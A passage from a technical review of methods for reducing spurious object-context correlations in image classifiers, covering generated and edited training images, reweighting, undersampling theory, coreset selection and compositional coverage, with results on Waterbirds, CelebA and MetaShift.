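Yadav and colleagues generate new backgrounds instead of reusing old ones. Their program finds and outlines the object, and an image generator redraws everything else from prompts such as "lake" or "forest" to make four variants of each training image. In the first round of training, the network learns to give variants of the same object similar features. It then learns the labels, using group DRO in the later passes. Without the first round, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5% to 89.6%, so the generated images accounted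 for only part of the result.

*DDB* (diffusion-driven balancing; Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) keeps each image's background and replaces the object. It starts with images that an ordinary network classifies with low loss, since these mostly show common object-background combinations. An image generator then replaces the object, for example by redrawing a landbird on land as a waterbird on land.

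Many of these edits fail, so the program discards an image if the ordinary network still detects the old class in it, or if the redrawn area contributes too little to the prediction of the new class. This removed 924 of 2,412 edited images on Waterbirds. On MetaShift, a collection of images of cats and dogs with various objects, it removed 299 of the 400 images in which the generator had tried to turn a dog into a cat, often because the dog was tiny or missing. Keeping the failed edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.0% to 91.3% on Waterbirds and from 85.8% to 81.7% on CelebA.

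SAGE, a method from Luo and colleagues, generates whole images and needs no context labels. It sorts each class into clusters of similar pictures and teaches an image generator a new word for each cluster. The generator then makes more images for small clusters than for large ones, until the training set has doubled in size. SAGE retrains the classifier's last layer on a second generated set, which has the same number of images for each group of clusters.

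Generated images help only if they show the right combinations of object and context. When Luo and colleagues asked for "a photo of" each class, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 73.2% to 70.5%. The targeted images raised it to 77.5%, and the full method reached 89.5%. Retraining the last layer on generated images, without adding any to the main training set, raised accuracy to as much as 88.6%, so most of the improvement came from that step.

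The table compares the worst-group accuracies reported in the papers. In MetaShift, the training images show cats with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes, but the test images show both animals with shelves.

| Method | Context labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
| Generative randomisation | Training and validation sets | 92.5 | – | 81.7 |
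| Diffusion-driven balancing | Validation set | 93.0 | 85.8 | 81.2 |
| SAGE | None | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |

The top three scores on Waterbirds are too close to rank. Yadav and colleagues report 88.4% for diffusion-driven balancing on that dataset, nearly 5 points below the figure in the method's original paper. Synthetic images have a clearer advantage on MetaShift, where they beat last-layer retraining by 6 to 9 points. On NICO++, another dataset of objects in varied settings, generative randomisation and last-layer retraining scored almost the same, at 87.4% and 87.3%.

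### Traces of editing

Editing can leave visible traces, such as a blurred outline or a grey box over a deleted object. If these traces occur more often with one label than another, they become a new shortcut.

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) gives an example of this problem. A network trained to detect tennis rackets in everyday photographs found 86.6% of the rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without. Covering the people in some of the racket pictures with grey boxes would introduce a new spurious pattern, because every picture with a grey box would contain a racket and the network could learn to detect the box.

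Their method, SPIRE, therefore adds and removes both objects. For a set of 200 pictures in which rackets and people usually appear together, it works as follows:

| | Original pictures | Edited pictures added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Person only | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Neither | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Half of the 80 new "racket only" pictures come from deleting a person and half from inserting a racket. The "person only" pictures come from deleting a racket or inserting a person, again in equal numbers. Grey boxes and inserted objects are therefore each as likely in pictures with a racket as in pictures without one.

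A trace can still help predict the label when combined with the context. In this example every edited picture breaks the usual pattern, so a network could learn that a person means a racket in untouched pictures and no racket in edited ones. That rule is right on 340 of the 360 pictures but misses every racket in untouched pictures without a person. As in the dark patches example, the totals are balanced but the mixture is still informative.

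SPIRE can't always balance the traces, even on their own. If two objects rarely appear together, as with ties and cats, balancing requires more pictures with both and more with neither. All pictures with an inserted object then contain a tie, and all those with a deleted object lack one. SPIRE also can't balance the traces when editing can't change the label. Deleting an aeroplane does not turn a runway into a street, so the grey boxes end up as closely associated with runways as the aeroplanes were.

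Even so, SPIRE helped a lot in the runway task, where average precision, a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 48.9 to 83.2 on a balanced mix of pictures. Across 29 object pairs in the full photo collection, the score rose only from 46.2 to 47.3 on a balanced mix and fell by 0.4 points on the original mix. Plumb and colleagues tested on unedited pictures, so a network could not score well by recognising traces of editing.

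Some of the newer methods are more exposed to this problem than others. Diffusion-driven balancing adds edited images mainly to rare cells, so an editing trace combined with the background can reveal the label. Background swapping makes every training image a composite, so there are no unedited images to distinguish from edited ones. Luo and colleagues describe another solution from an earlier method, From Fake to Real, which trains first on balanced generated images and then on real ones, without mixing the two.

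### Balancing without context labels

Many data sets record what an object is but not where it appears. In that case, a developer can try to infer each example's object-context cell from the behaviour of a network that has already learned the shortcut.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurs each training image and checks whether the network's prediction changes. A blurred lake still looks like a lake, so predictions based on the background should stay the same, while predictions for memorised exceptions should change. On Waterbirds, the test flagged 462 images, including 70% of those in the two rare cells, but only 37% of the flagged images came from those cells.

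Kumar then gave the flagged and unflagged images of each class equal weight. In a single run on one data set, worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true cells. Kumar argues that wrongly flagged images do little harm because they only give some common images extra weight. But these images also weaken the correction. The published rates imply that about 26% of the weighted waterbirds were on land and 18% of the landbirds on water, whereas using the true cells would give 50% for both. The background still predicted the label 78% of the time, down from 95%.

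Clustering relies on the fact that images with similar backgrounds tend to have similar features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) found pairs of Waterbirds images that networks treated as close matches because of the background, although the birds looked quite different. The method uses two networks to score separately how hard the background and the bird are to learn, then selects a small training set using both scores. Standard training on the selected 10% of Waterbirds improved worst-group accuracy by 11 points.

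Luo and colleagues checked how well their clusters matched the true contexts. On average, 93.7% of the images in a Waterbirds cluster shared the same background, a modest improvement on the 86% that would result from putting each class into one cluster. On CelebA the figures were 98.2% and 58%, so the clusters separated men from women very well. On MetaShift, which has four contexts, the clusters were only 72.5% pure. Small clusters may also reflect an unusual pose or lighting, in which case the generator adds variety without correcting the link between label and context.

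In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) infer each image's cell from its distance to the class centres, which are the average features of each class. Some images lie closer to the centre of another class, as a waterbird on land may lie closer to the landbirds. The method separates these images from the rest of their class, then averages the two groups with equal weight to estimate where the centre would be in balanced data. It then adjusts the features to bring images closer to these new centres and retrains the classifier.

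In their simplified model, each image has an object feature of size 1 and a context feature of size B, and the context matches the label with probability ρ. Leaving noise aside, the distances identify the rare images exactly when

(2ρ − 1) · B² > 1

The context feature has to be only about 5% stronger than the object feature when ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, but more than twice as strong when ρ = 0.6. A weak correlation can therefore go undetected and still affect the model.

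Li and colleagues reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% on Waterbirds with inferred groups. When they replaced these with random groups, accuracy fell to 74.0%, barely above the 72.6% of standard training. Their method didn't use context labels, but it benefited from learning the feature adjustment on validation images in which each type of bird already appears equally often on land and water.

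Class-conditional matching balances the data without assigning images to cells. Zhao and colleagues first train a network on part of the data, typically 30–50%, because training on a smaller sample makes the network's features depend more on context. They then weight the images in each class so that the average and spread of their features are as close as possible to those of the whole data set. In the skewed table, cows on sand would get more weight until the cows' average background matched the overall average.

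On Waterbirds and CelebA, images in the rare cells received roughly ten times the weight of the others. Compared with standard training, worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 85.3% on CelebA and from 66.7% to 75.0% on CivilComments. Equal averages and spreads, like zero correlation, do not guarantee independence. The result also depends on the first network's features. If they describe the animal as well as the ground, the weights will partly remove the differences between cows and camels that the classifier needs to learn.

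## What balance costs in training data

Balancing the skewed table of 100 photographs by dropping examples leaves only 20. Weighting keeps all 100, but the results then depend heavily on the ten rare ones. *Effective sample size* measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate an average as precisely as the weighted ones do:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

*On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021) attributes the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. In the skewed table, 90 photographs each have a weight of 0.56 and the other ten each have a weight of 5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 278, so n_eff is 100² / 278 = 36.

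The formula comes from setting the variance of a weighted mean, σ² Σw² / (Σw)², equal to the variance of an ordinary mean of n_eff examples, σ² / n_eff, where σ² is the variance of each example. The proof in *balance* (2023), a paper on software for weighting survey data, assumes that the examples are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that their weights are fixed in advance. When the weights depend on the data, the derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) also has to assume that an example's distance from the mean is unrelated to its weight. A classifier's losses probably vary most in the rare cells, where the weights are largest, and in that case 36 is too optimistic.

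When K cells count equally and cell c has n_c examples, the formula becomes

n_eff = K² / Σ (1 / n_c)

The smallest cells contribute the most to this sum. Adding five cows on sand and five camels on grass to the skewed table would raise n_eff to 65, while no number of additional cows on grass and camels on sand could raise it above 40.

The same calculation for the Waterbirds training set gives:

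| Method | Images kept | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Drop images until every cell has 56 | 224 | 224 |
| Weight all four cells equally | 4,795 | 652 |
| Weight for independence but keep the original totals | 4,795 | 1,192 |

None of these methods adds to the 56 waterbirds on land. Effective sample size describes the precision of an average over the whole balanced set, but worst-group accuracy may depend on that one group.

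Collecting 25 photographs for each cell in the first place would give an effective sample size of 100. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) prove a more general version of this advantage in *Representation Matters*. They consider estimating a fixed model's loss by choosing both how many examples to collect from each group and how to weight the groups. The estimate is most precise when each group's weight is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of its losses. If the losses vary equally in all groups, the weights should be equal, which means collecting the examples in the desired proportions.

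### Why the rare examples limit accuracy

In *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023) ask whether any algorithm could do much better than one that drops the surplus common examples. In their setting, an example is a number x between 0 and 1 with one of two labels. The training set has n_maj examples from a majority group and n_min from a minority group, the algorithm knows which group each example belongs to, and the test data contain both groups equally.

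They measure *excess risk*, an algorithm's error rate minus the lowest rate any classifier could achieve. The *minimax* excess risk is the lowest excess risk that any algorithm can guarantee on every problem the assumptions allow.

Suppose the groups are the two classes, with many cows and few camels. The theorem assumes that the density of x within each class changes gradually, with a slope of at most 1. The minimax excess risk is then at least

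1 / (600 · n_min^(1/3))

The number of majority examples does not appear. To classify an animal at a given x, an algorithm has to compare the densities of cows and camels there. Unlimited photographs of cows would determine the density of cows exactly, but the density of camels would remain uncertain, and so would the comparison.

A simple algorithm achieves the same rate. It discards majority examples until the groups are equal in size, divides the range of x into about n_min^(1/3) bins, and predicts the more common label in each bin. Its excess risk is at most a constant divided by n_min^(1/3), so halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. The algorithm is "minimax optimal", which means that no algorithm can improve on its worst-case excess risk by more than a constant factor. Other methods may still do better on particular data sets.

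Majority examples can be more useful if x predicts the label in the same way in both groups and only the distribution of x differs. The theorem for this case uses the *overlap* τ between the groups, which is 0 if they share no values of x and 1 if their distributions are identical. (Formally, it is one minus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of values.) The lower bound becomes

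1 / (200 · [n_min(2 − τ) + n_maj τ]^(1/3))

The expression in square brackets acts as an amount of useful data. With 1,000 minority and 9,000 majority examples, it takes these values:

| Overlap τ | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

The majority examples start to matter once τ is around n_min / n_maj, or one ninth here. The guarantee for dropping examples does not improve as τ rises, so a better algorithm may exist when the overlap is large.

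For photographs, the overlap depends on what x describes. Whole pictures of cows on grass and cows on sand have almost nothing in common, but descriptions of the animal alone could be nearly identical. Background swapping uses this overlap by separating the animal from the ground. The theorem doesn't rule out gains from such methods, since it applies to algorithms that know nothing about how the groups differ beyond the stated assumptions. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that beating undersampling requires using the structure of the distribution shift.

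They also tested the theory on neural networks. They started with 2,500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs, and used 80% of each for training. The training loss gave more weight to dogs. Adding only dogs raised accuracy on a balanced test set by about 6 points, while adding only cats helped little or not at all and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adding both in the original 5:1 ratio was less than 2 points better than adding dogs alone.

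Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, found that extra examples of the common class can help when the data also contain a misleading context. They used Camelyon17, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. Their training sets had 100 positive images, 90% of them from a hospital that supplied only 10% of the negatives. They varied the number of negatives per positive but drew equal numbers of each class during training.

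Average accuracy over the four combinations of label and hospital was lowest with one negative per positive. It rose with a moderate surplus of negatives, then fell at 30 to 1. Part of the improvement may come from the cell counts:

| Negatives per positive | Positives from other hospitals | Negatives from the associated hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 |

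The surplus negatives added images to a rare cell, which the extra cats could not do. Surplus negatives can also expose accidental patterns. If half of all images have an irrelevant feature, the probability that n positives all have it or all lack it is 2^(1−n), or 1 in 16 for five positives. A large number of negatives would show that the feature is equally common in the other class. Hackstein and Bender attribute the fall at a 30:1 ratio to the effects of severe imbalance on training.

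The benefit did not appear in every test. After the link with the hospital was removed, the F1 score, which combines missed positives and false alarms, was 87.8% with ten negatives per positive and 86.8% with thirty. For detecting smiles in portraits, the F1 score rose from 77.6% to 81.3%. The training sets in these experiments also grew as they became less balanced, so the results do not show that unequal classes are better for a fixed number of images.

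### When extra examples make a classifier worse

Common examples can make a classifier worse, so dropping them can help. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain how this happens in a linear classifier that fits every training example. With the usual logistic loss, long training leads such a classifier to the *maximum-margin* boundary, which lies as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. The most extreme examples therefore determine where the boundary goes, and a larger sample usually contains examples that are more extreme.

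Suppose a single measurement separates cows from camels, and each species follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Among 10,000 cows, the one closest to the camels lies on average about 3.9 standard deviations from the cows' centre. Among 100 camels, the one closest to the cows lies on average only about 2.5 from the camels' centre. The boundary runs halfway between these two animals, about 0.7 standard deviations too close to the camels, so more new camels fall on the wrong side. Dropping 9,900 cows removes this shift on average.

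The effect depends on the *tails* of the distribution, meaning how far its rare values extend. If the measurements instead followed a uniform distribution, with fixed upper and lower limits, large samples of both species would reach almost to those limits, so the boundary would stay near the middle and dropping cows would make almost no difference.

Unequal numbers of examples across object-context cells make a classifier rely more on the context. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe each example by an object feature and a context feature. The most extreme examples in the common cells may lie further from their cell's centre than those in the rare cells. If the difference exceeds the distance between the centres of the two contexts, the classifier approaches the one it would learn without the rare cells. The researchers prove that dropping examples then lowers the worst-group error, assuming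 that all cells have the same symmetrical shape and that the data are perfectly separable.

The paper tested this on real images by reducing a trained network's features to the four combinations that explained about 99% of the variation, then fitting a linear classifier to them. Dropping images to balance the cells raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. The features had noticeable tails, as the theory requires, but the paper suggests only that the tails might contribute to the improvement.

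Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95% to 90%. Some loss is unsurprising when the test data contain the same correlation as the training data. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients relies partly on the spurious feature when the penalty is set to minimize ordinary test error.

Dropping examples is less attractive when the model cannot fit them all. This often happens in last-layer retraining, where there are relatively few features to combine. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied this situation for two classes of unequal size, assuming bell-shaped features and squared loss. The weight that equalises the two classes' error rates is

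r + (r − 1) · (d/n) / (2π − d/n)

r is the size of the common class divided by that of the rare class, π is the rare class's share of the data, d is the number of features and n is the number of examples. With unlimited data, the second term disappears, leaving the usual weight r. With limited data, the rare class needs more than an equal share of the total weight.

In one of their examples, the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature. The usual weight is 4, and the formula gives 7, which puts about 64% of the total weight on the rare class. For classes whose centres are four standard deviations apart, the paper's equations give these error rates:

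| Retraining method | Error in the worse class |
|---|---|
| No weights | 9.4% |
| Drop common examples until classes are equal | 9.1% |
| Usual weight of 4 | 5.6% |
| Adjusted weight of 7 | 5.5% |
| Lowest possible error with unlimited data | 2.3% |

Most of the gain here comes from weighting examples rather than dropping them. Adjusting the weights adds little, but it matters more with smaller samples. Stromberg and colleagues retrained a network to recognise straight hair, which 21% of CelebA portraits show, and estimated that only three combinations of features mattered. Based on that estimate, the adjustment raises the weight from 3.8 to about 5.3 for a sample of 20 portraits, and the larger weight produced much better accuracy on the worse-performing class. For 1,000 portraits, the two weights are almost the same.

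If d/n is more than twice the rare class's share, no finite weight makes the error rates equal, so the correction fails. These results concern classes of unequal size. Applying them to object-context cells would require a separate weight for each cell, and the paper gives no formula for that case.

### Dividing a fixed number of examples

A developer who is still collecting data can choose how many examples to take from each group. Rolf and colleagues model the loss on group g as

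loss_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + c_g

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total. The first term shrinks as the group itself gets more examples. The second shrinks with examples from any group, because some of what a model learns applies to all of them. The last term is the loss that remains however much data there is.

If a group makes up a share γ_g of the population, the training share that minimises average loss over the population is proportional to

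(γ_g · σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

Suppose 10% of the population belongs to a minority and both groups have the same σ. Average accuracy is then highest when the minority makes up 25% of the training data if p = 1, or about 19% if p = 0.5. Even a developer who cared only about average accuracy would therefore need more minority examples than the population's proportions would give, but fewer than equal groups would.

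Equal cells are the best choice in this model if every cell matters equally and has the same σ. When p = 1, a cell with twice the σ should get twice as many examples. A developer might therefore want more photographs of animals on sand if dunes often hide their legs.

The model assumes that p and q are the same for all groups and that examples from every other group are equally useful. It also leaves out shortcuts. According to the formula, adding cows on grass can never increase the loss for cows on sand, since a larger n can only reduce the second term. The maximum-margin analysis shows how adding them can increase that loss.

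Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five data sets, allowing p and q to differ between groups. In a set of animal and vehicle pictures, nearly all of each group's improvement came from its own examples. The loss fell roughly in proportion to n_g^(−0.5), so halving it took about four times as many pictures from that group. For book reviews, online-course records and census data, the total number of examples had more influence.

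Average loss often changed little over a wide range of group shares, even where the losses for individual groups changed considerably. A developer could therefore help one group without lowering overall accuracy much. The exceptions came at extreme shares. For the animal and vehicle pictures, average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. Weighting helped most when one group was very small, but training on better-chosen proportions worked better than correcting poor ones afterwards.

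In another test, they used 5,000 book reviews to estimate the formula and predict which shares would minimise the loss for the worse-off genre. Over ten trials, the predicted shares gave a lower average loss for that genre than equal shares or the population's proportions. But for a new collection of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which 5,000 reviews they started with.

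In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) propose an easier way to predict when subgroup proportions will make a difference. They measure how differently a pre-trained network represents two groups with the same label. If it represents chest X-rays of older and younger patients with the same diagnosis almost identically, what it learns from one group should apply to the other.

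Researchers fine-tuned networks on coloured digits, chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. For each way of grouping the data, they made 11 training sets of the same size, in which one group's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. On the X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the training set included any. On the skin images, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10 points lower when the training set had none from that source.

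Several common explanations failed to predict these differences. Groups that were rare in the original training data did not consistently benefit from a larger share, and neither did groups on which the network performed badly. The distance between the groups' representations was a better guide. Alloula and colleagues measured it by total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely separate ones. If the distance is at most ε for each label, they prove that

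change in group accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

The guarantee applies to two classifiers trained on the same fixed features with different group proportions. At a distance of 0.01, accuracy in a group can change by at most 2 points more than overall accuracy. At 0.17, the distance measured between digits above and below 5, the limit is 34 points, so the guarantee is useful only when the groups are very similar. In the experiments, larger distances generally went with larger effects even when the groups were less similar. This pattern also held when whole networks were trained instead of just the last layer.

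The measure helped predict which groups were worth balancing for two large radiology models. Balancing by sex or race had little effect, while balancing by imaging procedure or the angle of the X-ray improved average accuracy across the groups by 2 to 3 points.

These experiments varied the number of examples from each group but did not deliberately link groups to labels. A network might be as accurate for women when trained without them as when trained with them, but still use sex as a shortcut if most of the pneumonia patients in its training data were women. Similar representations therefore suggest that groups don't need equal totals, but the link between label and context still matters.

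### When a biased model supplies the labels

More balance can be harmful if the labels for rare object-context pairings are unreliable. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied *weak-to-strong* training, in which a weaker teacher model labels data for a stronger student model. The student often becomes more accurate than its teacher. The experiments measured this gain while varying the share of rare pairings in the unlabelled data.

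The experiments used four image collections, including Waterbirds, and several pairs of pre-trained networks, fitting only the last layer of each. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student's gain in accuracy over the teacher grew as the unlabelled data became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from skewed data, the gain was positive if the unlabelled data had the same skew, but shrank as the share of unusual pairings rose towards 50%. The teacher did not change during these comparisons, so a smaller gain meant a less accurate student.

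A teacher model that relies on the ground will label many cows on sand "camel". Adding more pictures of cows on sand then adds more wrong labels, even though the pictures are better balanced.

The theory behind the experiments uses a linear model that predicts a number. If teacher and student represent the context very differently, the part of the student's error due to spurious correlation grows with

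(η_u − η_ℓ)²

where η_u is the share of unusual pairings in the unlabelled data and η_ℓ is their share in the teacher's training data. With η_ℓ = 0.05, this term is zero when η_u is also 0.05 and about 0.2 when η_u is 0.5. The best η_u can lie elsewhere if the two models represent the context in similar ways.

Liu and colleagues partly repaired the damage by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less. With a biased teacher and balanced unlabelled data, this selection removed a disproportionate number of unusual pairings. The student improved in most comparisons, even though its new training set was less balanced.

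### Choosing a small subset

Developers sometimes save computing time by training on a *coreset*, a selected part of a large data set. Selection can weaken or strengthen the link between label and context, even if the developer has no context labels. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested this on ten data sets. They measured a subset's bias as the largest value of P(context | label) / P(context), which is 1.8 for the skewed cow and camel table and 1 for the balanced one.

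Many selection methods score each example by difficulty, commonly measured as the distance between a network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. Examples with unusual contexts tend to score high, so choosing the hardest examples usually reduces the bias and choosing the easiest increases it. In a collection of car pictures with misleading nearby objects, the bias was 1.54 for the hardest 10%, 1.92 for a random 10% and 2.0 for the easiest 10%. Selecting images by how far their features lie from those of a typical example left the bias close to that of a random subset on most of the realistic data sets.

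The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, after training on 40% of the data. The "balanced" subsets were chosen using context labels so that the cells were as equal in size as the available examples allowed.

| Data set | Random | Balanced | Hardest | Easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 83.3 | 74.6 | 30.2 |
| Cars with nearby objects | 52.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 58.6 |
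| CivilComments | 77.4 | 72.0 | 63.0 | 43.2 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 71.1 | 38.3 | 79.0 |

Choosing the hardest examples beat random selection on six of the ten data sets, tied on one and did worse on three. Balanced selection beat it on seven. On CelebA, unusually, the easiest examples gave better worst-group accuracy than the balanced subset.

Very small subsets of hard examples often performed badly despite having the lowest bias. On Waterbirds, the hardest examples were useful only when the subset contained more than about 10% of the data. Hard examples include mislabelled and highly unusual images, which can dominate a small subset.

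To separate the effect of difficulty from that of balance, Dharmasiri and colleagues built subsets with the same number of images from each cell but varied how they chose the images. On Waterbirds and the car pictures, taking the hardest images in each cell gave results similar to or worse than choosing at random. Removing the hardest 3% of the whole data set before selecting the next hardest examples helped in some very small subsets. In subsets of 2% and 5% of Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy even though the subsets were more biased.

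## How many contexts each object needs

A balanced training set has the same number of photographs for every object-context combination it contains, but it may still lack most of the possible combinations. *Coverage* is the share of possible combinations that appear in training.

Weighting cannot supply examples of object-context combinations that are missing from the data, and collecting every combination soon becomes expensive. Collection would be much cheaper if a model could see each object in a few contexts and then recognise it in the rest. Researchers call this ability *compositional generalisation* and test it on *held-out combinations*, which are absent from training even though the object and the context each appear there in other combinations.

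### A grid with gaps

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, describe coverage with two numbers. In their (n, k) framework, each of two factors takes n values, and each value appears in training with k values of the other factor. The training set therefore contains nk of the n² combinations, and coverage is k/n. With four animals, four grounds and k = 2, training covers half of the grid:

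| | Grass | Sand | Snow | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Seen | Seen | – | – |
| Camel | – | Seen | Seen | – |
| Horse | – | – | Seen | Seen |
| Goat | Seen | – | – | Seen |

Object i appears in contexts i through i + k − 1, wrapping around to the first context after the last.

Suppose each filled cell has 100 photographs. Every animal then appears 200 times, and so does every ground, but the ground still narrows the choice from four animals to two. For any grid of this kind, the mutual information is

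I(Y; C) = log₂(n / k)

This is 1 bit, half of the 2 bits of uncertainty about the animal, and it reaches 0 only when k = n. The empty cells therefore leave a shortcut even though the filled cells are equal. A network that relied on this shortcut would do badly on held-out combinations, because it would favour the two animals it had seen on that ground and rule out the correct one.

Large web collections have gaps too. Uselis and colleagues checked which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images with captions. Most of the pairs they checked never appeared, and plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or missing. The collection is large enough to include many such pairs. A thousand nouns and a thousand adjectives make a million pairs, so 400 million captions could include each one 400 times if people did not favour common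 combinations. Captions may overstate the gaps, though, since few people would write "tiny seat" under a picture of one.

### Training on part of the grid

Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to name both factors in each image. Their data sets included coloured handwritten digits, irregular drawn shapes, computer-generated rooms containing a coloured object, and rendered animals against various backgrounds. From each training run, they kept the version of the network that did best on the test images, which made the test easier than it would be in practice.

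With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost 100% accurate on new images of the combinations they had seen. When a digit appeared in a colour it had not had in training, digit accuracy fell to about 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing. The networks may have used colour as a shortcut. Each colour had appeared with only two of the three digits, so a network that relied partly on colour would tend to rule out the third, which was the correct answer in the test. Accuracy fell much less for other factors, by 3 points for the orientation of the irregular shapes and 17 points for the colour of the object in the room.

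More images of the same combinations helped little. With n = 3 and k = 1, training sets were made up to four times larger, with up to 30,000 images for some data sets and 120,000 for others, but accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on seen ones. This was a severe test, because if every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, no number of images can show whether a label refers to the digit or the colour. A further test used MPI3D, a set of photographs of real objects with controlled shapes and colours. Each value appeared with two of its three possible partners, so the images contained the necessary information, but adding more still did not help.

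More combinations helped, even when the total number of images stayed the same. The table shows accuracy on unseen combinations for networks trained on 60,000 images. The vision transformer is another common type of image network.

| Data set | Combinations per value | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 4 of 10 | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Coloured digits | 8 of 10 | 95.1% | 94.5% |
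| Irregular shapes | 13 of 14 | 80.1% | 66.0% |

The irregular shapes remained difficult with only one combination per value missing, so no single level of coverage is enough for every task.

Raising n also improved accuracy on unseen combinations, even when k stayed the same and coverage therefore fell. One possible reason is that a network can tell three shapes apart by a crude feature, such as their width, but needs a fuller description to distinguish fourteen. The fuller description is more likely to still work in a new context.

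Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, had already found that variety matters more than quantity. One of their grids had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six camera angles. They held out one cell from each row and column, then trained networks on increasing numbers of the other cells while keeping the total number of images fixed. With more cells in training, accuracy on the held-out cells improved substantially, but accuracy on new images from the training cells fell somewhat because each kind of vehicle looked more varied.

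Network design also mattered. Two separate networks, one for the vehicle and one for the angle, did much better on held-out combinations than one network that shared its layers between the tasks, but slightly worse on familiar combinations. Separate networks require many more parameters as the number of factors grows. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) designed a partly shared network that adds 16% to the number of parameters, compared with 600% for full separation. It improved accuracy on unseen combinations by 23% over standard networks. With three or more factors, a designer can also aim to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination, which helped robots with new tasks in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026).

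### What changes inside the network

A network could fail on a cow in the snow because its features do not describe the cow, or because its last layer misreads features that do. To tell these apart, Uselis and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to each network's features, using images of every combination. If the new classifier succeeds, the features contain the information. They found roughly three phases:

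| Coverage in training | New classifier, fitted to all combinations | Original network on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Below 80% | About chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% |
| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most data sets |

In the middle phase, the network represents both factors, but its original last layer works only for the combinations it was trained on. Retraining that layer fixes this if the developer has examples of the missing combinations. In the final phase, the features have a simpler structure, so those examples are unnecessary.

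That structure is called *linear factorisation*. The features f of an image are a list of numbers, or vector, and they factorise linearly if they are the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for the context:

f(object o in context c) = u_o + v_c

Replacing sand with snow then changes the features by the same amount whichever animal is in the picture. In the four-by-four grid, this makes it possible to calculate the features of a cow on snow without a photograph of one:

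cow on snow = cow on sand + camel on snow − camel on sand

The camel and sand vectors cancel, leaving the vectors for cow and snow. To measure how closely real features follow this pattern, the researchers used R², the share of the variation in the features that such sums explain. R² rose above 0.8 only in the final phase.

### Why two contexts can be enough in theory

If the features factorise perfectly, Uselis and colleagues prove that k = 2 is enough to recognise every unseen combination, however large n is. Their argument has three steps:

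1. Average the features over all the images in each filled cell, so that differences in position, lighting and so on cancel out.
2. Treat each average as an equation, u_o + v_c = average. With k = 2 there are 2n equations for 2n unknown vectors, which a computer can solve.
3. Build a classifier that measures the object part of the features and ignores the context part.

One of the equations in the second step follows from the others, although the published proof treats them all as independent. The conclusion still holds because the object vectors are measured from their average, so they add up to zero, and this supplies the missing equation. The solution also requires the filled cells to form a single chain linking all the objects, as they do in the grid above.

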